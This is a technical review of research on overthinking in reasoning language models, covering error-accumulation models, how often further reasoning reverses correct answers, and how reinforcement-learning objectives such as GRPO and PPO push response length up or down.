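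The version presented at the 2026 ICLR conference includes an experiment on error correction, according to Papernotes' online summary, *When More Is Less*. The researchers trained a 6-layer GPT-2 on solutions that sometimes contained a mistake followed by its correction. The best number of steps then fell by at least half at every problem size they tested. A plausible reason is that a model that can fix a failed step can risk attempting harder ones. The summary misprints the formula for $Z$, so its other details may also be wrong.

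Repair can also change the shape of the curve. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* describes revision with two probabilities, the chance $b$ that a revision breaks a correct answer and the chance $f$ that it fixes a wrong one. If accuracy is $p$ before a revision, afterwards it is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose each revision breaks 2% of correct answers ($b$) and fixes 10% of wrong ones ($f$). A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 54% after one revision, while one that starts at 95% falls to 93.6%. With further revisions, accuracy in both cases levels off at $f/(f+b)$, or about 83%, whereas in Wu and colleagues' formula it eventually falls to zero. In Lorup's measurements of Qwen3.5-9B at different token budgets, accuracy seems to level off rather than fall towards zero.

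Whether repair helps depends on how well the model can tell correct steps from incorrect ones. *Self-Verifying Reflection* (2025) proves that a model improves by checking its own steps if its checking errors stay within certain bounds. In experiments on multiplication and Sudoku with very small models, reinforcement learning made the checks more frequent but not reliably more accurate.

The content of the extra steps matters as well as their number. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained small models to find the shortest path through a network. With the same total amount of training text, models trained on longer solutions with backtracking did better on new networks than models trained on efficient solutions. Adding arbitrary repetition to the solutions did not help and sometimes hurt, so the benefit didn't come from length alone.

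### Does the formula describe reasoning models?

In the formula, $N$ is the number of pieces in a single solution. A reasoning trace usually contains several solutions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than four per response in Chen and colleagues' tests, and roughly half of its text came after the first correct answer. If a model works out the right answer in five steps and then spends another 20 checking it, $N$ is still 5. The extra steps can cause an error only if the model gives up that answer, which the formula doesn't cover.

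For the same reason, the formula can't explain what happened when Ghosal and colleagues kept adding "Wait" to traces that were already complete. The house-profit calculation was finished and correct long before the model changed its answer. The formula also doesn't explain why models write past the peak. Wu and colleagues even argue that reinforcement learning should move a model towards its optimal length.

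Reasoning traces are also too long for the simple account of error accumulation to be right. Qwen3 averaged about 125 steps on GPQA and got 55.8% of the questions right. If every step were essential and no mistake could be repaired, a 1% risk of error per step would limit its accuracy to 28%. Either its steps are much more reliable than that, or many of them don't affect the result, or it repairs some of its mistakes. The last two are probably both true, because these traces contain so much redundancy and self-correction.

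Some of the predictions may still hold. The best-supported one, that problems with more steps need longer reasoning, agrees with Lee and colleagues' results.

The prediction that stronger models need shorter chains is less well supported. In the same study, accuracy peaked at greater lengths for reasoning models than for conventional ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the formula, because $M$ measures how much a model can do in one step, and learning to write long traces may not change that. But we can't assume that reasoning models would show the drop from 14 steps to 4 that Wu and colleagues found in conventional models.

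Accumulating errors would also help explain why answers varied so widely in the versions that Nohara and colleagues trained to reason longest, since random errors lead to many different wrong answers. But random errors alone can't explain why the most common answer became correct on more questions.

### A risk that grows with every step

In Wu and colleagues' formula, the tenth step is no riskier than the first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the risk rises as the chain gets longer. They study tasks in which a model must keep track of an exact state, such as the order of a set of items after a series of swaps, where one slip makes everything after it wrong. Their formula for the risk at step $d$ is

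$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the basic risk, $\gamma$ is the rate at which it grows, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier text reliably. For GPT-4o, their values imply a basic risk of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of getting through $m$ steps without an error is then at most

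$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

The table compares this limit with GPT-4o's accuracy on permutation puzzles, in which the model must find a series of moves that turns one arrangement into another. Depth is the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle. The last column shows the accuracy that a constant risk would give if it were set to match the result at depth 10.

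| Depth | GPT-4o's accuracy | Growing risk | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| 50 | Below 10% past this depth | 10% | 29% |

The growing risk fits much better than a constant one, but Guo and colleagues estimated their values from the same kind of curve, so the fit isn't independent evidence. Deeper puzzles are also harder because the model has to find the moves as well as keep track of them. The number of possible routes grows quickly with depth, which alone could make accuracy fall faster than a constant risk predicts.

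Depth measures how many moves a puzzle needs, not how long the model reasoned. Guo and colleagues use it as a stand-in for chain length and conclude that extended reasoning causes the failures. Their curve shows that puzzles needing more moves are harder, as Shojaee and colleagues also found with the Tower of Hanoi. It doesn't show that a model would solve a 30-move puzzle more often if it wrote less.

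Like Metel and colleagues, they blame the model's attention. As the text gets longer, attention spreads over more of it, which makes the current state harder to pick out. In their view, the limit is the amount of usable information that attention can deliver at each step, not its total capacity. By their estimate, a single attention layer in GPT-4o could distinguish about $2^{18{,}425}$ states, while 16 items can be ordered in only about $2^{44}$ ways.

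The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Attention became more spread out in their measurements, but this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in risk that their formula requires. The rest would have to come from weaker attention to the most important tokens, which they did not measure independently. They also describe the link between their capacity calculation and the error formula as an open problem. Metel and colleagues' success with hiding old attempts gives the idea some support, though their method also favoured short attempts.

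To test their account, Guo and colleagues compared it with a rival in which models fail because they prefer the wrong length.

| Test | Rival's prediction | Guo and colleagues' prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from training on traces of the optimal length | At least 5 points | Less than 3 points | 0.9 points |
| Gain from prompts that encourage longer reasoning | More than 10 points | Less than 2 points | 0.8 points |

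The results count against the rival, but they don't test Wu and colleagues' theory. Guo and colleagues chose the rival's numbers themselves, as they acknowledge, and Wu and colleagues attribute failure to accumulating errors, not to a preference. Wu and colleagues' formula would also predict a small gain from longer reasoning for a model already near its peak. The training result is harder to reconcile with their theory, because their own GPT-2 models gained a lot from training on solutions of the best length. But those models learned simple sums from scratch, which is very different from retraining a large model on puzzles.

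Accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues call this point the deterministic horizon and regard it as a limit of the architecture. Across twelve models, accuracy on the permutation puzzles was 17% to 42% with written reasoning and 76% to 94% when the models could use tools, for example to run a program.

This kind of limit may not be fixed, since two models with the same design can learn to handle different lengths. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that, for simple tracking tasks, the mathematical structure of the task determines how well learned reasoning extends to longer problems, so it seems unlikely that all tracking tasks share one limit.

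Guo and colleagues limit their claim to exact tracking. They expect longer reasoning to remain useful on word problems like those in GSM8K, which need few sequential steps. But Ghosal and colleagues measured a clear fall in accuracy on GSM8K when they forced models to keep reasoning. A problem that needs only a few steps can still produce a 16,000-token trace, which a theory based on the problem's depth doesn't cover.

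### Splitting a choice into smaller choices

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, also find an intermediate optimum, but they start from the number of possible answers. They treat answering a question as choosing one of $K$ possible answers. A model can choose among all of them at once, or make $n$ smaller choices among $m$ options each, where $m^n = K$. For example, choosing among 4,096 answers is equivalent to making four choices among eight options each.

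For a model trained on $D$ examples, they derive an upper limit on the error of a single choice that grows in proportion to

$$m^{2/d}D^{-1/d}$$

The number $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, roughly how many independent ways they can vary. More options mean more error because the model has to separate categories that lie closer together. A chain of $n$ choices has at most $n$ times the error of one choice. If $d$ is 4, the error of a choice grows with the square root of $m$, and 4,096 possible answers give the following limits:

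| Number of choices | Options per choice | Relative limit on total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

The best number of options per choice is $e^{d/2}$, which is about 7.4 here. Splitting a choice that already has fewer options than that increases the error limit, so very small tasks don't benefit from splitting. For example, with four possible answers and the same $d$, replacing one direct choice with two choices between two options raises the limit from 2 to 2.8. Nadgir and colleagues connect this with the finding by Shojaee and colleagues that reasoning can lower performance on easy puzzles.

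They argue that a hard problem doesn't necessarily need a long chain, and say that this differs from Wu and colleagues' claim. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the largest possible benefit from reasoning and the best number of choices, $(2/d)\ln K$, both depend on $d$ and the number of possible answers, $K$. A problem with more possible answers therefore still needs a longer chain, but squaring the number of answers only doubles the length.

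Their experiments support the theory's starting point more than the optimum it predicts. In an image-recognition test, a model's error rose with the number of categories roughly as the theory predicts, as long as each category contained similar things. When the reasoning model Qwen3-32B had to answer GSM8K problems immediately, its uncertainty about the next token was about as high as on ordinary encyclopedia text. It was far lower when the model followed a written solution. This agrees with the idea that reasoning replaces one difficult choice with several easier ones, but it doesn't show that too many choices do harm.

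The optimum is also very sensitive to $d$. The image test implied a dimension of about 6.5, while earlier research on similar data had put it at about 15. The best number of options per choice would be about 25 with the first estimate and about 1,800 with the second. Without a much better estimate of $d$, the theory can't predict how long a reasoning trace should be. Another limitation, which Wu and colleagues' formula shares, is that the theory assumes the chain ends as soon as the model reaches an answer.

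## Do models talk themselves out of correct answers?

Reasoning models often continue after reaching an answer, and sometimes they replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The most striking estimates overstate how often this happens. In the mathematics tests where researchers counted changes in both directions, more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

The highest estimate comes from Caldarella and colleagues, who forced models to answer after every step of a trace. In addition to their GPQA tests, they tested Qwen3 and InternS1, an open scientific model, on AIME 2025.

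| Model | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct answer | Steps in the full trace | Steps to the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

On 33.3% of questions, both models had a correct answer at some point where their reasoning was cut off, but a wrong one at the end. Taken at face value, this means Qwen3 can solve nearly the whole exam but gets a third of it wrong because it keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer.

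### Testing the 91.7%

Caldarella and colleagues don't say how many questions or attempts these figures are based on. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and 58.3% of 30 is 17.5, so the scores can't come from one attempt at each problem. A score of 58.3% would fit 7 correct answers out of 12 questions or 35 out of 60 attempts. If there were only 12 questions, one more or one fewer correct answer would change the score by about eight points.

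A larger problem, as on GPQA, is that stopping at the first correct answer counts a lucky guess as a full success. On a question with four options, ten independent guesses include the right one 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$), so a model that knew nothing would seem to have found the answer and then lost it. Real forced answers are far from independent, because cutting the trace at neighbouring points mostly gives the same answer. But over a long trace, the answer needs to change only a few times to cover most of the options.

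Blind guessing rarely works on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but a model partway through a problem can guess much better. Suppose its reasoning is cut at 100 points, and the answer forced at each one has a 2% chance of being right, independently of the others. At least one answer will be right 87% of the time, even though the model never came close to knowing it.

Qwen3's 25.0% with no reasoning is also suspiciously high. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, made three reasoning models answer AIME 2024 questions immediately, 64 times each. The most common answer was right on 3.3% of questions for DeepSeek-R1 and on none for the other two. Qwen3 is a different model and took a different year's exam, and it may have seen some of the problems in training. It may also have written some working after the forced ending. In that case,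 a correct forced answer would partly reflect new reasoning, and the trace up to that point may not have contained the solution.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that reversals are more common on free-form questions, which is a good argument against blind guessing as the main cause. But the model could still be wavering between two or three plausible answers, which can happen in any format. Free-form questions may also give the model more chances to reverse, since Qwen3's AIME traces had three times as many steps as its GPQA traces. A later study sampled several answers at each cut, which separates answers a model gives consistently from lucky ones.

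### What a reversal looks like

In one of the paper's examples, a model has to count bricks in a picture. It reaches the correct answer, 6, but keeps reasoning and mistakenly treats two bricks on the right side as missing. The rest of its arithmetic is correct, but its final answer is 5.

Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 reversals to see what usually goes wrong. For each one, another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared the trace up to the last correct cut with the full trace and classified the main error as visual, calculation or logical. Visual errors are misreadings of the picture, as with the bricks. Calculation errors are mistakes in arithmetic or algebra. Logical errors cover everything else, including contradictions and unexplained changes of answer.

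Calculation errors were not the most common type in any of the 30 combinations of model and test set, and their highest share was 20.6%. Visual errors reached 73.8% for one model on picture-based mathematics, and logical errors reached 70.9% for another.

All of these reversals come from models that reason about pictures, so the shares may be quite different for Qwen3 on AIME. The logical category is also very broad, and the judging model had to pick a type even when the cause was unclear. If a forced answer was right by luck and the final answer was wrong, the judging model would probably label that a logical error too.

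The same models' chance of still being correct fell to about 20% roughly 100 steps after the first correct forced answer. Their traces averaged only about 17 steps in the early-stopping test, so a trace that runs 100 steps past a correct answer is very unusual. It probably runs that long because the model never settled on the answer.

### Repairs and reversals

A fairer measure than stopping at the first correct answer is to compare how many answers change from right to wrong with how many change from wrong to right. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) call these changes negative and positive flips in *When More Thinking Hurts*, and define the flip ratio as the number of negative flips divided by the number of positive ones. A ratio above 1 means further reasoning loses more correct answers than it gains.

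Their example of a negative flip is an AIME counting problem. With 4,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 gave the correct answer, 220. With 8,000 tokens, it flagged a possible overcount and changed the answer to 198.

The definition is useful, but the flip counts can't be right. The paper reports 79 negative and 24 positive flips after 12,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, yet accuracy fell by only 0.9 points over the same range.

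A more reliable count comes from Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*. They looked only at answers that the model had written in its trace, and not at forced ones. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each place where a trace arrived at a possible final answer. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the 426 answers marked in a sample of 100 traces. For any set of traces,

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{accuracy of first answers} + \text{repairs} - \text{reversals}$$

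where repairs and reversals are the numbers of changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, divided by the number of traces.

Kang and colleagues applied this to eight reasoning models, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, with 3,427 traces each on five mathematics test sets. More than 90% of the time, consecutive answers in a trace were both right or both wrong. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of the total. The reasoning after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model.

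All eight models therefore made more repairs than reversals on average. The checked traces contained about 3.3 further answers each, so if fewer than 2% of those answers were reversals, reversals affected at most about 7% of traces. This is far below the 33.3% from forced answering on AIME 2025.

Forced answering can detect when a model was leaning towards the right answer but never wrote it down, whereas Kang and colleagues' count misses these cases. But a model presumably has to reach an answer before it can talk itself out of it.

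Learning from traces with a lot of checking also seems to help models get the answer right the first time. Kang and colleagues trained two conventional models on traces cut off at different points, from the first written answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of training tokens the same. Training on the longest traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points over training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3.

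Caldarella and colleagues' early-stopping test also suggests that further reasoning corrects more answers than it spoils, because stopping early lowered accuracy. Even when they waited for five unchanged answers instead of two, which left traces of 8.9 steps on average, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

They conclude that shorter reasoning doesn't prevent reversals, and also compare two models to support this. VL-Rethinker was trained to think at length, while DualMind-VLM learned to decide whether a question needs long thinking. DualMind-VLM used less than half as many steps (11.2 against 23.4) with almost the same accuracy (66.3% against 66.6%). Its reversal rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker, which is a modest improvement, if anything, and the models differ in more than length.

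### Sixteen answers at every cut

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the effect of luck by having the model answer 16 times at each point where they cut off its reasoning. They used six open models and 963 questions, with 16 traces per question and a cut about every 256 tokens. The share of correct answers at a cut shows how firmly the trace up to that point supports the right answer. They made these measurements partly to compare methods for stopping a trace early.

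Let $P(k)$ be the share of correct answers after step $k$, $L(k)$ the number of tokens up to there, $n$ the last step, and $k^*$ the earliest cut with the highest share. Guan and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}$$

$$\text{accuracy degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

Suppose a trace has 8,000 tokens. The model answers correctly 4 times out of 16 with no reasoning, 14 times after 3,000 tokens, and 12 times at the end. Its accuracy peaks at 3,000 tokens, so the overthinking ratio is 62.5% and the accuracy degradation is 12.5 points.

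| Test set | Average overthinking ratio | Average accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| All four | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

The average loss per model ranged from 5.6 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking to 13.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. MATH-500 had the largest share of tokens after the best cut but lost almost no accuracy, so more wasted tokens did not always mean a larger loss.

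On AIME, the two Qwen3 models lost only 1.5 and 2.5 points, against the 33.3 points that Caldarella and colleagues report for Qwen3. The model versions and exams aren't identical, but the counting method probably explains much of the gap. If the model answers only once per cut, one lucky answer is enough to count the question as a lost success, whereas with 16 answers per cut it adds only about six points to that cut's score.

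Luck still inflates the new figures. Accuracy degradation can never be negative, because $k^*$ is defined as the best cut. Picking the best of many noisy scores favours those that were too high by chance. In the example with a constant 2% chance of success at 100 cuts, the model loses nothing by continuing, but this method would give a loss of about 12 points.

Guan and colleagues also calculated the average loss with fewer answers per cut. It was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with 16, so it was still shrinking. These four values lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers, which is typical of this kind of noise. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that noise accounts for around a fifth of the published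 average.

Lucky guesses may also inflate the GPQA figure. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answer has some chance of picking it before it starts to reason. If it then reasons its way to a wrong option, that chance drops to zero, and the drop counts as lost accuracy. About 37% of the full traces on GPQA ended with a wrong answer. If each began with a 25% chance of a lucky guess, this effect alone would produce about 9 of the 17 points. It can't explain the 12.4 points on LiveCodeBench, where the model has to write a working program.

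Averaged over all models and test sets, accuracy rose from 36.3% with no reasoning to 72.3% after the full trace. Early in a trace, accuracy rose between cuts more often than it fell. Later, it mostly stayed the same, and in some stretches it fell more often than it rose. Only long traces reach those stretches, so more of the attempts there were already going badly. Even so, if continuing to reason does more harm than good anywhere, it is most likely there.

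### A wrong first impression

Reversals may be less common than the largest figures suggest. To explain them, Dang and colleagues propose that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, and that a conflict between this guess and the answer it reaches by reasoning causes it to check again. R1, for example, tends to guess 2 when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". It then counts 3, which is correct, but goes on checking.

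They estimated the model's first impression of each question from the 64 immediate answers and measured how far it was from the model's answer after reasoning. Across three models and three sets of questions (letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024), traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger gaps than for the other half.

Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. Dang and colleagues respond that the number of tokens before the first written answer was about the same whatever the size of the conflict, so the extra length came afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that the questions were similarly difficult, although one question can be as quick to answer as another and still be harder to be sure about.

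They also ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written its first answer. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 54%. Accuracy fell slightly on letter counting but rose from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 (one problem) and from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025 (three problems).

Those gains came largely from traces that would otherwise have got stuck repeating the same text, so they are weak evidence about reversals. Besides removing a first impression, deleting the question leaves the model with less to check its answer against, which might be enough to make it stop sooner.

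In the other, more direct experiment, Dang and colleagues changed the model's first impression by training it on short statements of the answer to particular letter-counting questions. They used 500 questions on which the model's guesses had been good and 500 on which they had been bad. For comparison, they trained other copies on statements about unrelated questions.

| Questions | Training statements | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
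|---|---|---|---|
| Good first guesses | Wrong, about other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Good first guesses | Wrong, about these questions | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Bad first guesses | Correct, about other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Bad first guesses | Correct, about these questions | 412.1 | 76.6% |

A planted wrong answer made the traces 28% longer and lowered accuracy by about six points, while a planted correct answer shortened the traces and raised accuracy. This is good evidence that an initial wrong answer can cause both extra reasoning and errors, at least in letter counting. It doesn't show how many of the errors were reversals, because Dang and colleagues don't report whether the model first counted correctly and then switched to the planted answer. The model may sometimes have used the planted answer from the start.

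Most of their evidence is about length. In the strawberry example and many others, the model keeps checking and still ends with the correct answer, so a conflicting first impression explains wasteful overthinking better than it explains harmful overthinking.

### Leaving a good idea too early

A model can also go wrong by dropping a promising approach before it reaches an answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They divided the responses of QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 into lines of thought, which often begin with words like "alternatively". Wrong responses were on average about three times as long as correct ones and switched between lines of thought about five times as often. Hard questions could account for much of that difference.

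In one of their examples, QwQ has to find a point that satisfies two equations. It correctly identifies the equations as ellipses, which could have led to the answer, but drops this approach after 411 tokens. It then goes through 24 more lines of thought and ends with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

Wang and colleagues found that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought. They gave each line of thought, along with the right answer to the question, to two models distilled from R1, and counted it as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to that answer.

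This test is too generous to support the 70% figure. In a check on 55 lines of thought known to be wrong, the judging models accepted 10, or 18%. If these errors are independent, a response with six wrong lines of thought has a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept, and long wrong responses often have many more than six. Unlike the model that wrote the response, the judging models also had the right answer, which makes it easier to see how a vague idea might lead there.

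An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They made switching between lines of thought less likely by lowering the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each one, which divided the odds of such a word by about 20. They chose these settings on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, then tested them on AIME 2024 with 32 samples per problem.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the penalty | Switching words before | Switching words with the penalty |
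|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

QwQ gained almost six points, so it probably was giving up on some good ideas too soon. But R1 gained only one point even though it used less than half as many switching words, which suggests that switching didn't cause most of its mistakes. QwQ's gains on other tests were also small, at 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.6 on the hardest MATH-500 problems.

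Underthinking needs a different remedy from harmful overthinking, because the model has to spend longer on one approach before it has a correct answer to lose. Forced answering can make underthinking look like harmful overthinking. If the cut falls in the middle of a promising line of thought, the model may finish the calculation and give the right answer. If it would have switched to another approach and failed without the cut, the case counts as a correct answer lost through too much thinking, even though the model abandoned the idea before finishing it in the full run.

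## Does reinforcement learning reward length?

Accumulating errors and abandoned answers may explain how long reasoning goes wrong, but not why models write so much. Many researchers blame training, though they disagree about how it affects length. Zhai and colleagues argue that a reward for correct answers includes no penalty for wasted tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the GRPO formula penalizes long wrong answers too little. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that reinforcement learning moves a model towards its optimal length.

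### A reward with no price on tokens

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same credit after 200 tokens as after 20,000. Reinforcement learning can include a discount that makes later rewards worth less, which would favour shorter answers. But developers usually train language models without one, as Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*.

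Zhai and colleagues' proof uses a simplified model of reasoning. A question needs $K$ units of progress. At each step, the model can attempt some progress, which succeeds with probability $p$, write filler, or stop. It gets a reward of 1 if it has made at least $K$ units of progress when it stops, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

$$\text{chance of success} - \lambda \times \text{expected number of steps}$$

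where $\lambda$ is the price of a step. With an outcome reward, $\lambda$ is zero. The theorem states that in this case no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal, because the model could always improve its chances by trying for longer.

As stated, the theorem is wrong. Consider a model that keeps trying until it has made $K$ units of progress and then stops. It always succeeds and takes $K/p$ steps on average, or six steps if $K$ is 3 and $p$ is one half. No strategy can do better, and this average is finite. The proof itself uses a strategy like this one to beat the others, but it mistakenly calculates the chance of failure as if the number of attempts did not depend on whether they succeeded.

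The result does hold if the model can't detect whether its attempts have worked. Suppose one success is enough and each attempt works half the time. A model that stops after five attempts fails 3.1% of the time, and one that stops after ten fails 0.1% of the time. Each further attempt slightly reduces the chance of failure and carries no penalty, so the model should continue until it runs out of space.

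Real models are somewhere in between, since they often recognise a correct answer but can't be certain of it. Kang and colleagues found that the reasoning after the first written answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. An outcome reward favours such checks no matter how many tokens they use. If a 1,000-token check raises the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 96%, it adds 0.01 to the expected reward. A penalty of 0.00002 per token would subtract 0.02, so the model would get a higher expected reward by stopping.

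This is a reasonable explanation for wasteful overthinking, but it can't explain harmful overthinking. In Zhai and colleagues' model, progress is never lost, so further reasoning can't turn a right answer into a wrong one or lower accuracy. The argument also gives little indication of how much waste to expect. Once a reasoning model has made enough progress, filler doesn't change the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. And if unlimited reasoning were the best strategy, a well-trained model would use all the tokens it was allowed, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged only about 1,000 tokens on GSM8K.

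### Dividing by the length of the answer

Liu and colleagues found a more specific problem in GRPO. An attempt's advantage, its score relative to the other attempts, is the same for every token. But the full training objective also divides by the attempt's length:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

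- $G$ is the number of attempts at the question.
- $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage.
- $w_{i,t}$ compares the probability that the model now gives to token $t$ with the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. It starts at 1.
- The clip function limits how far a single update can change that probability, with $\epsilon$ setting the limit.

Some versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

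Suppose two wrong answers, one with 500 tokens and the other with 5,000, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length penalizes each token of the short answer by 0.002 and each token of the long one by 0.0002.

This matters when the model chooses between stopping and going on. Suppose two attempts reach the same wrong result after 500 tokens. One stops there, and the other writes "Wait" and continues for another 4,500 tokens without finding the mistake. Training makes both choices less likely, but it pushes ten times harder against stopping, so "Wait" becomes more likely relative to stopping even though it didn't help.

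Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more credit. Whether a model's average response grows therefore also depends on how many attempts are wrong and how long they are.

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more tokens to penalise. They are right about the total penalty, since 500 penalties of 0.002 and 5,000 penalties of 0.0002 both add up to 1. But Liu and colleagues' argument is about the penalty on each token, which falls as the answer gets longer.

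Another explanation, from Fatemi and colleagues, is that penalising a wrong answer makes its end marker less likely, so the model tends to continue. But the penalty also makes every other token in the answer less likely, including any "Wait", so this alone doesn't show that responses will get longer.

### Correcting the formula

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length. If the constant is 5,000, every token in both wrong answers gets a penalty of 0.0002. The total penalty is then 0.1 for the short answer and 1 for the long one.

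Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each formula on problems from MATH, rewarding only correct answers. At first, responses grew longer as the reward rose with both formulas. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

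This is good evidence that the choice of formula can cause some of the extra length. It doesn't explain all of the extra length, because responses also grew with the corrected formula. Dr. GRPO makes two changes, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that wrong answers are responsible for the added length. It compared two simpler training methods, one using only correct responses and one using both correct and incorrect ones. Including the incorrect responses led to longer outputs.

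DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a group of attempts and divides by the total number of tokens. Suppose a group contains a right and a wrong answer of 500 tokens each, and a right and a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens each. Each of the 11,000 tokens then counts equally in the average, whichever answer it belongs to. A long wrong answer no longer gets a lower penalty per token than a short one, and here it has ten times the total influence on training.

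### When every attempt is wrong

The same bias appears in code for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method that GRPO simplifies. Liu and colleagues checked five widely used PPO libraries, and all five divided by the length of the response, a step that isn't in PPO's mathematical definition. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

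Fatemi and colleagues analyse PPO with this division included. PPO uses a second model to estimate, at each token, how much reward to expect. A setting called $\lambda$ (unrelated to the price of a step above) controls how far the final reward spreads back through the text. With the usual value of 0.95, its influence shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end. The average loss, which training tries to reduce, is then roughly

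$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $R$ is the final reward minus the reward the model had expected. If $R$ is −0.5, the loss is 0.02 for a 500-token answer and 0.002 for a 5,000-token one, so a longer wrong answer looks less bad. If $R$ is positive, a shorter answer looks better.

To test this, they trained R1-Distill-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems it had never solved despite many attempts. The loss fell as responses got longer. The loss formula would produce that correlation whatever made the responses grow, so the correlation doesn't prove that the loss caused the growth. But the growth can't have come from rewarding better reasoning, because the model never got a reward for a correct answer.

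GRPO had the opposite effect on four problems of the same kind, shrinking responses to fewer than 80 tokens. When every attempt is wrong, each has the average reward, so its advantage is zero. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model still influenced training, and Fatemi and colleagues think this penalty was lower for short responses. GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers can therefore only come from groups with both right and wrong attempts.

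Training tends to shorten responses on problems that the model can sometimes solve. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 16%, 25% and 37.5% of the time on average. With both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy rose. They then trained the same model with PPO on eight of the hardest MATH problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and inside a final-answer box, not on length.

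| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
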